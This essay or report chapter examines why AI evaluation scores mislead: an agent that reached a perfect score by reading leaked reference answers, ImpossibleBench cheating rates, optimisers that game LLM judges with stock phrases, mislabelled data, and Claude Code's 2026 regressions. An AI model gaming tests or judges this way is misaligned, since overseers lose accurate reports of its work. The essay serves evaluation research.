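The missing 31.9 points count toward the adaptivity gap, as the term was used for the support assistant, because the agent would lose them on fresh cases whose answers it could not access. But they came from access to the answers rather than from tuning, and a holdout would not have exposed the problem if its answers had been stored in the same place.

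### Canary cases

A mistake in one of the 47 reference answers revealed that the agent hadn't earned its perfect score honestly. The answer required it to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an agent that reviewed the contracts honestly could pass at most 46 cases.

Wahi turned the accident into a method called the canary case, a test that no system can pass fairly, placed among the ordinary ones. If a system passes it, something is wrong with the test, and the team investigates before trusting any result. The name comes from computer security, where a canary is a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. One canary per suite takes little work to write and can reveal a leak without anyone having to guess how it happened.

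Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, on this principle. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set of software repairs, but only 2.9% in a set of short programming problems. At the lower rate, a single canary would miss the problem about 97% of the time.

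A canary can also raise a false alarm. When Zhong and colleagues checked their impossible repairs, they removed 8.8% of one type and 3.4% of another because the original solution, or no change at all, passed the altered tests. A lenient LLM judge might also pass a canary, which would reveal a different fault from a leak. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes another kind of canary that avoids most accidental passes. Random values are hidden in the test environment where a system doing the task legitimately would never see them, so a system that reproduces one has almost certainly accessed something it shouldn't have.

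Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a passed canary as a sign of possible cheating, not proof of it, and warns that a selective exploit may avoid the canary. The paper also advises teams to report canaries separately from the main score and to keep them out of the tuning cases, where an optimiser would try to fix them like any other failure and might write a false rule to pass them.

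Canaries would not have helped with the support assistant. Its engineers would have known which case was the canary and left it alone while writing a narrow rule for each of the others.

### Wording that pleased the judge

Even when an optimiser cannot access the answers, it can raise a score by exploiting the judge. The judge that graded the agent's reasoning sometimes failed correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase. In one case, it marked the agent wrong even though the agent and the human reviewer had both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent objected because the contractor did not control revenue, and the reviewer objected because such a clause belonged in another type of contract.

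The optimiser found this weakness without being told about it. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of vocabulary the judge rewarded. The reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. A score that changes this much with vocabulary is a poor measure of reasoning, even if some of the new passes may have been sound explanations that the judge had wrongly failed before.

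The size of the jump is uncertain. A set of cases would need at least 65 to produce both percentages, and no compliance suite has more than 19. The two figures must therefore combine results from several suites or come from different numbers of cases.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) reproduced the effect in three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. They used GEPA, the optimiser that Lumer and colleagues applied to their research agent. In one task, a model had to connect two words through common phrases and then list possible faults in its own answer. An LLM judge read the whole response, so the model could gain marks by admitting no faults. Across the tasks, tuning generally raised the flawed score and lowered a separate measure of what the researchers wanted.

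The optimised prompts usually stated the trick in plain language. When another language model was told what to look for and deleted those passages, the true score rose again. A team can also read its own prompt and delete instructions that serve only the grader. However, Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for exploits in these runs, so the results don't show how often it would find them without being told to look.

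Training a model against a judge can produce much larger errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school math problems without writing out its reasoning, judge its own answers, and train on the verdicts. On a test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

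Zhou also derives a limit on the damage. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, so it overstates accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

The overstatement can't exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is the accuracy. With an accuracy of 20% the limit is 80 points, and the measured overstatement was about 74. When the model could write out its reasoning and got 84% right before training, the overstatement after training was 8.6 points. A judge can therefore add at most ten points to the score of a product that is right 90% of the time, though that could be enough to hide every failure.

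The overstatement also depends on what the judge rewards. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a judge that gave extra marks for a known feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a benchmark of health questions, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

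### A judge tuned on 15 repositories

Tuning a better judge to fix this problem carries the same risk as tuning a product. Wahi used 15 repositories to tune the prompt of the code-quality judge, which gives ratings from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 (80%). With the same prompt, they matched on 51.9% of all 54 repositories. If the judge matched on the same 12 again, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

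Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated 15 of the repositories, and a language model tuned to match the engineers rated the other 39, so the source of the ratings probably changed along with the cases. The report is also inconsistent about the size of the tuning subset, which it elsewhere describes as ten cases.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found a similar fall in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a study with human labels throughout. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to tune a judge's prompt on 540 machine-written texts that they had rated for faithfulness to the source data. DeepSeek's agreement with the human ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.555 on those texts and 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. Three other models, one of them at two settings, used the same prompt, and their agreement changed by at most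 0.05 between the two sets. The held-out texts were evidently not much harder, so the prompt had probably become fitted to DeepSeek's mistakes.

Rewriting the marking scheme did little to improve Wahi's judge. The original prompt matched 46.3% of the 54 ratings, and four rewrites matched between 42.6% and 46.3%. A sixth version, which made the judge give its reasons before its score, matched 51.9%. Wahi calls this the only reliable gain, but it is a gain of just three repositories over the original prompt, and each version was run only once. The gain is also probably due partly to luck, since it comes from the best of six versions.

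Zhou found a much larger effect from a related change. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method suits problems with a single correct answer better than contract reviews, where several findings may be valid.

In an early version of the tuning loop, the grading code silently entered a 3 whenever a rating was missing. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire marking scheme with a placeholder, so the judge's output no longer contained any ratings and every score became a 3. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's own scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop then selected the broken prompt as the best, and only a human check caught the mistake.

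Even a judge that agrees reasonably well with people can be poor at choosing between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. The judge picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, and two answers to the same prompt often got the same score. In a separate test with pairs of answers, having the judge compare the two directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%.

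### One inverted label

A wrong reference answer can do lasting harm once an optimiser acts on it. The program that turned the contract reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text and marked the clause as compliant if that text was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled "compliant".

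The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at reviewing contracts.

This can happen because the loop keeps a new prompt if the pass rate on the tuning cases doesn't fall. Deleting a correct rule makes the agent pass the mislabelled case, and no other case fails if no correctly labelled case tests the same rule. The tuned agent could then miss the same omission in every later contract, whereas without tuning the wrong label would have lowered one score by one case. The risk is especially high for small suites because they often have only one case for each rule.

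Wrong labels also do harm when developers put labelled examples into prompts. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested models that sort texts into fixed categories, giving them labelled examples similar to each input. When 30% of the examples in the pool had wrong but plausible labels, one model lost 7.0 points of accuracy and six others lost an average of 12.6. Errors that all favoured the same wrong category lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 13.8 points more than errors spread over several. The faulty label program's errors were one-sided in this way, because it only mislabelled violations as compliant.

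Scattered errors are less serious. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the examples still improved the first model's accuracy by 8.1 points over a prompt with no examples.

### Nineteen held-out cases

Tuning also appears to have produced a real improvement. Wahi split the largest suite, with 100 cases, into 81 for tuning and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the held-out ones. The models that wrote and reviewed the changes never received the held-out cases, and only results on the tuning cases determined whether a change was kept.

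The loop's restrictions may have helped. They normally allow at most two edits and one new example per round, and the reviewing model rejects text copied from a tuning case. It also has to check whether a rule would still be correct on an unseen contract. In this run it accepted the first draft, which needed no later repairs, so the loop had little opportunity to overfit.

Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim about new cases. The gains were nine cases out of 81 and two out of 19. Even if the new prompt broke nothing, the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 15 points. The result is evidence against a collapse on new cases, but it can't rule out a moderate adaptivity gap.

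The same kind of judge also graded both groups. As Wahi notes in the follow-up paper, new cases can show that a system has memorised old ones, but they can miss a trick that raises the judge's scores on any case. The preamble that raised the reasoning score would probably have raised it on held-out clauses too.

For smaller suites, the loop holds back four to eight cases, which Wahi calls "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". Each case is worth 25 points in a holdout of four and 12.5 in a holdout of eight. By the formula for clean sweeps, passing all four cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and passing all eight with a rate of up to 31%. Suites with fewer than 20 cases get no holdout, so none of the seven compliance suites would get one. The support assistant's 40 cases would qualify for a holdout of eight.

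## Claude Code in spring 2026: the tests passed and users saw worse results

A test suite with no leaked answers or lenient judges can still mislead, because users do things that its test cases leave out. In March and April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, got worse for many users while the company's own tests showed little wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes and describes what testing had shown before each one.

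### Three changes in seven weeks

All three changes were in the software around the model. The API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected, so a test that called the models directly would have shown no decline.

| Change | Start | End | Result of the checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
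| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | No fault found |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | No loss in several weeks of testing |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced waiting on most tasks, so the team made it the default and told users why. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The team made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default. On 7 April, the company reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

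The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. When a session has been idle for more than an hour, the system no longer has a processed copy of the conversation and must read it all again, which is slow and expensive. Engineers decided to delete the old reasoning at that point to shorten the text. The system should have deleted it once, but it did so again on every later turn, and Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

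This code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check single pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product) and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. One of them, which changed how Claude's thinking was displayed, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

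Anthropic calls these stale sessions a corner case, but some customers worked mainly in them. The software developer Simon Willison counted 11 open on one computer, after closing dozens more. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. The company added it to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which made it less likely to be a chance result among many evaluations. The company withdrew the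 instruction.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. In a suite of 40 cases, three percentage points is just over one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 cases for each version if it tested the versions on separate samples. If it ran both versions on the same cases and their results differed on 10% of them, about 870 cases would be enough.

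### Coverage and judgement

The tests missed the caching bug and the harm from the length limits because of gaps in coverage. The checks evidently didn't reproduce what happens after a long pause in the version customers had, and the first set of evaluations didn't include the kind of task where shorter answers hurt results. Both are therefore examples of the distribution gap.

Lowering Claude Code's effort level was mainly a failure of judgement. Internal evaluations had shown a loss of accuracy and the team accepted it, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. No test suite can determine how much accuracy a programmer would give up for a faster answer. The evaluations may also have understated the loss, if the internal tasks were easier than customers' work. The company did not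 publish the size of the loss it measured.

The postmortem doesn't show that tuning to the suite caused any of this. The length limits come closest, because the team spent weeks adjusting the prompt for a new model and checking the changes against a fixed set of evaluations, which could create an adaptivity gap. But the account fits equally well if the team wrote one reasonable instruction and tested it on too few kinds of task.

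Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. In a September 2025 postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), it described three bugs in how it served its models and admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the finished work passes such a run, even though a person watching it would see the mistakes.

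Each change affected different people at different times, and Anthropic at first found user complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. More systematic evidence came from outside the company. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. The symptoms match those in the postmortem, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. The audit had the advantage of using records of real work, including any pauses and long conversations.

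In response, Anthropic said more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and engineers will keep testing the effect of single lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence in exchange for something else will also get a waiting period and a gradual release. The company is also improving its automated code reviewer, after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the caching bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

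The broader test suite would help catch another bad instruction. For a fault like the caching bug, having staff use the public version and releasing changes gradually are probably better protection, because they expose a change to ways of working that nobody thought to test. They also let users object before everyone has the new default.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Researchers in software reliability have long treated finding failures and estimating the failure rate as separate jobs that need separate samples. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls them debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester looks for failures to remove, and so picks inputs that seem likely to cause them. An operational tester draws inputs at random, in the same proportions as users send them, and the share that fails estimates the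 failure rate in use.

Those proportions make up the operational profile, a list of everything a system does and the probability of each item. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, presented a method for working them out at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives the example of a call-forwarding service where fax calls made up 15% of use, so they got 15% of the test cases. Seven operations accounted for 99% of use, while recovery from a hardware failure had a probability of one in a million. Musa also considers how critical an operation is, since a rare one can matter a great deal.

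If *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a user sends input *t*, the failure rate in use is

*θ* = the sum of *Q*(*t*) over all inputs *t* on which the system fails.

Fixing a fault therefore improves reliability only by the probability of the inputs that the fault affects, so a tester can fix many faults and barely change *θ*.

Frankl and colleagues consider a program with six faults. One affects 1% of inputs in real use and the other five affect 0.1% each, so the program fails 1.5% of the time. Two testers each run six tests and repair whatever faults they find. The operational tester runs random inputs. The debug tester aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each of the five rarer faults but only a 1% chance of finding the most common one.

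| Six tests | Chance of finding at least one fault | Average failure rate after repairs | Chance that the failure rate is now 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| Debug | 96.9% | 1.24% | 4.1% |

The debug tester almost always finds something and delivers a slightly better program on average, but is less likely to reach the 1% target, which requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones. If the debug tester knew better where the large fault lay, they would win easily. The researchers conclude that debug testing can be the better way to improve a program, especially one that already fails very rarely, but that it can't show how reliable the program has become.

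Their model favors debug testing in one respect, because it assumes that every repair removes the whole fault and adds no new one. But when developers edit a prompt, a narrow rule may remove only a tiny part of a fault, and a general one can break answers that were correct, as in Commey's experiment.

Debug tests also stop finding new faults. In 1990 the software tester Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive a familiar poison. testRigor's *The Pesticide Paradox* quotes him saying that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". This happens because developers repair the faults that a set of tests can reach, leaving the ones it can't. When a suite has passed for a month, its next pass is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain.

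Beizer did not conclude that testers should sample from real use instead. Frankl and colleagues cite him as attacking Cleanroom, a development method that generally does without debug testing, for leading to "false confidence". His objection has some force for a small team. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 67% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 40, while an engineer who has read a complaint about it can write a test that finds it immediately.

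The two jobs can require opposite choices of test cases. A developer who blogs as NinjaHawk tested whether Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was getting worse after its release, and reported the results in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026). NinjaHawk began by running 2,336 exam-style questions four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, but it got roughly 97% of the questions either always right or always wrong, and those were of little use for detecting a small change. NinjaHawk kept 78 that the model got right only some of the time. On these it scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with a standard error of 1.8 points for each comparison with the first period.

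The panel is a reasonable way to detect declines, because it concentrates on questions where even a small one would show. But it would be a very misleading estimate of accuracy, since the same model answered 93% of the original pool.

### Weighting by traffic

Suppose that the assistant passes all 40 cases, and that the kinds of question in the suite make up 85% of traffic. On fresh questions of these kinds it is right 95% of the time. The other 15% of traffic consists of kinds that no case covers, such as customers who return to a conversation after a day or ask about two accounts at once, and there it is right 60% of the time. Field accuracy is the average weighted by traffic:

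0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60% = 89.75%, or about 90%.

| Kind of conversation | Share of traffic | Cases in the suite | True success rate | Failures per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the suite | 85% | 40 | 95% | 42.5 |
| Missing from the suite | 15% | 0 | 60% | 60 |
| All | 100% | 40 | 89.75% | 102.5 |

More than half the failures come from kinds of conversation that the suite doesn't cover. If the engineers made the assistant perfect on every kind the suite covers, field accuracy would rise to 94%. Raising accuracy on the missing kinds to 95%, the assistant's current accuracy on the rest, would bring field accuracy to 95% and would probably be easier.

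A holdout would uncover only part of the problem. If the company set aside fresh cases of the kinds its tests cover, which make up 85% of traffic, and sampled them in proportion to traffic, it would expect a score of 95%. The company would then see the five points it had gained by tuning to the 40 cases or by luck, but not the five points lost on the kinds its tests leave out. However thoroughly it tested the covered kinds, field accuracy could still be anywhere from about 81%, if the assistant failed at everything else, to about 96%, if it succeeded at everything else.

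Forty conversations drawn at random from all traffic would give an unbiased but rough estimate of the assistant's pass rate. The assistant would pass about 36 of them on average, and all 40 only 1.3% of the time.

Anthropic engineers used traffic in this way for a different purpose in August 2026, when they set out to make claude.ai faster. Wang, Attard and G. (2026) report in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* that the team concentrated on four user journeys that made up 95% of activity. For one of these, a fresh page load, the 75th-percentile time until a user could type fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55, meaning that three quarters of loads took no longer than that.

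How a team divides its traffic into categories matters as much as the weight it gives each one. A profile that listed only what programmers ask Claude Code to do, such as fixing a bug or writing a test, could have had every percentage right and still missed the caching fault, which depended on how long the session had been idle. Frankl and colleagues account for this by treating the whole sequence of inputs since a fresh start as one input, so the same request in a new session and in a day-old session counts as two different inputs, and each needs its own share of the tests.

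### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

The 60% in the example is invented, but researchers can measure how much accuracy a system loses on a new source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this loss for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content and instructions hidden in emails or documents. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt.

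The results are in AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

The classifier's AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets that also supplied training data. Fomin then tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, and the AUC pooled over all the datasets was 0.912. The classifier put 0.3% of pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Some of the fall may come from pooling scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales need not match. But accuracy also fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points on each of the six datasets with an official test set, and three other language models had AUC gaps of up to 16.5 points.

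The first test met the usual rule for a holdout, that no test prompt had appeared in training. It still failed as a forecast because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by, for example, labelling anything that looked like an email from the Enron collection as harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

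### Code that passes its tests

Even when the inputs are representative, the tests may check only part of what users need. Open-source programming is well suited to measuring this, because maintainers decide whether to accept each proposed change. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compares maintainers' decisions with the results of automatic tests. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

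Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the models' changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes this time, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

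After this adjustment, the share of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction was still 24 points lower on average than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

Some changes were rejected for style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. Passing those was a grading error by any standard. Whether it was also an error to pass the changes rejected for style or conventions depends on what the user wanted. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about style as much as a maintainer who has to keep working on the code.

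The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each got a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the objections and does not take the gap as a limit on what the models can do. On the other hand, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. OpenAI has also stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of problems into training data.

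Code that passes a maintainer's review can still need fixing later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 changes by AI coding agents that popular projects had merged, along with 5,044 human changes from the same projects and period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain part of the difference. When an agent's change needed a fix, the same agent made it in 69.6% of cases.

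### Why teams keep old tests

Repeated tests stop finding new faults, but there can still be good reasons to keep them. *Reasons to Repeat Tests*, from Satisfice, a consultancy that teaches software testing, starts by arguing for variety. It compares testing to searching a minefield, where someone who keeps walking the same path will miss the mines elsewhere. It then gives ten exceptions, the first of which is a change to the product. A test that passed yesterday is worth running again today if someone has altered the code, because the change may have introduced a fault where there was none before.

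This applies especially to products built on language models. A small deployer changes the prompt often, and the model developer may replace the underlying model, so a pass from last month is weak evidence about the current version. One sentence added to the prompt can affect answers on any subject. Musa ran regression tests after every version with a significant change and included all critical operations each time, even rare ones.

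Another reason on Satisfice's list is low cost. Once a case exists, rerunning it takes seconds and costs little, so it can be worth rerunning even if it rarely fails. A third is importance, when a fault has already hurt an important user and must not come back. An engineer who runs 40 such cases before each release will sometimes learn within minutes that an edit about refunds has broken the answers about invoices. Without those cases, it might take a week of complaints to find out.

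The caching bug would now make a good regression case. A test could open a session, simulate an hour's pause, continue for several turns, and check that Claude's recent reasoning is still there. Nobody would have written this test before March 2026, because nobody had thought of that failure. It would catch the same mistake in later releases, but passing it would be almost no evidence that a release is free of other new bugs.

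## Legal research tools and an AI-text detector: advertised accuracy checked by outsiders

Anthropic used its evaluations of Claude Code to decide what to release. Other companies advertise accuracy figures, which customers usually have to take on trust. In a few cases, academics or government lawyers have challenged such figures for legal research tools, a detector of AI-written text, and software that summarises patients' records.

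### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Courts have reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, so lawyers have a particular reason to fear hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. From late 2023, the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), released AI tools that they said largely solved the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said the company's technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

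The technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant cases and statutes, then gives them to a language model along with the lawyer's question. This lets the model work from real documents, but its answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong documents or the model misreads the right ones.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or adapted 162 questions and took the other 40 from a legal benchmark and a bar-exam course. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false assumption, such as the idea that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing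 sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

The researchers registered the questions with an outside body on 22 March 2024, before testing the tools on them. Registration prevents testers from selecting questions by their results. A critic who tried 1,000 questions and published only the 200 with the worst answers would understate a product's accuracy, just as developers who tune a product to 40 cases overstate it. The researchers had tried one question beforehand, and they reworded a few during the test. In the journal version of the paper, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report that leaving out the reworded questions barely changed the error rates.

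One of three graders marked each answer by hand and put it in one of three groups:

- **Accurate:** the answer is correct and its sources support the main points. An answer that covers only part of the question can still count as correct.
- **Incomplete:** the tool refuses to answer or gives an irrelevant answer, or the answer is correct but cites no sources for its main points.
- **Hallucinated:** the answer contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the claim.

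A fourth evaluator, working only from the written rules, regraded a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77. Some individual grades are therefore doubtful, but this much disagreement can't account for error rates of 17% or more.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
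|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered the same questions without a legal database, but none had a rate close to zero.

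Some of the errors were elementary. According to one Westlaw answer, Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a matter of federal law. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real case with a real citation, but another judge had written the opinion.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to include a mistake. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, about 26% of its answers would contain an error, instead of 17%. By this rough calculation, length accounts for about half of the difference between the two tools.

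### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI draws on guides and templates, and the company said the tool was not intended for case law research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the "nearly zero" remark had been about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not tested. The same executive then explained that the company rarely saw "a made-up case name or a made-up statute", which is a narrower claim than saying the tool made no errors.

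The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the study came out, and Magesh and colleagues tested the tool in late May. It answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

Thomson Reuters then argued that the study's questions did not resemble real use, and suggested that some were of types it rarely or never saw. Its own tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company reported an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". It also pointed out that the product's home page had warned of occasional inaccuracies since launch.

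Leaving out the most obviously unusual questions, the 22 with a false assumption and the 30 about simple facts, would not raise Westlaw's accuracy from 42% to 90%. Westlaw gave about 85 accurate answers in all. Even if it got none of those 52 questions right, it would have answered only 85 of the other 150 accurately, or 57%. To reach 90%, Thomson Reuters would also have to treat many of the ordinary research questions as unrepresentative. Leaving out the questions with a false assumption would not help, because the tools were most accurate on those.

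Different definitions of accuracy could explain more of the gap. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and properly sourced. If the company's lawyers counted every answer without an error as accurate, the comparable figure for Westlaw would be 67%. Thomson Reuters published the 90% figure without its questions or grading rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from the choice of questions.

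Magesh and colleagues agree with the objection that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday research. They chose hard questions because they wanted to find out whether the technique had solved the problem, as the advertisements suggested. Only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask, and the researchers urge them to disclose it. They add that the mix of questions depends on the marketing, since lawyers will ask more of a tool they believe is reliable.

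This answers the claim that hallucinations are gone, but it doesn't refute the 90% figure, because a tool could be right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 42% of the time on hard ones. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, August 2024) reported that customers had submitted over 1.5 million questions to the Westlaw tool. Even at 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate.

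LexisNexis disputed the study's definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer told LawSites that the definition was broader than the company's, and that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate. He said "linked" in the advertisement means that the user can open the cited document, and that the company has been unable to verify any citation without a link. By this definition, the answer about the fictional judge passes because it cited a real case. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question and still be free of hallucinations in this sense.

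Dahn, who runs Westlaw's product management, also objects to the word "hallucination". He prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, and a customer may care just as much about a real case that doesn't apply. He also argues that a single percentage hides how much errors differ in harm. A wrong footnote in a correct answer is easy to spot, but an answer that is wrong throughout may go unnoticed even when someone checks its sources. He says such answers were quite rare in the company's testing. He thinks lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate fell to 1%.

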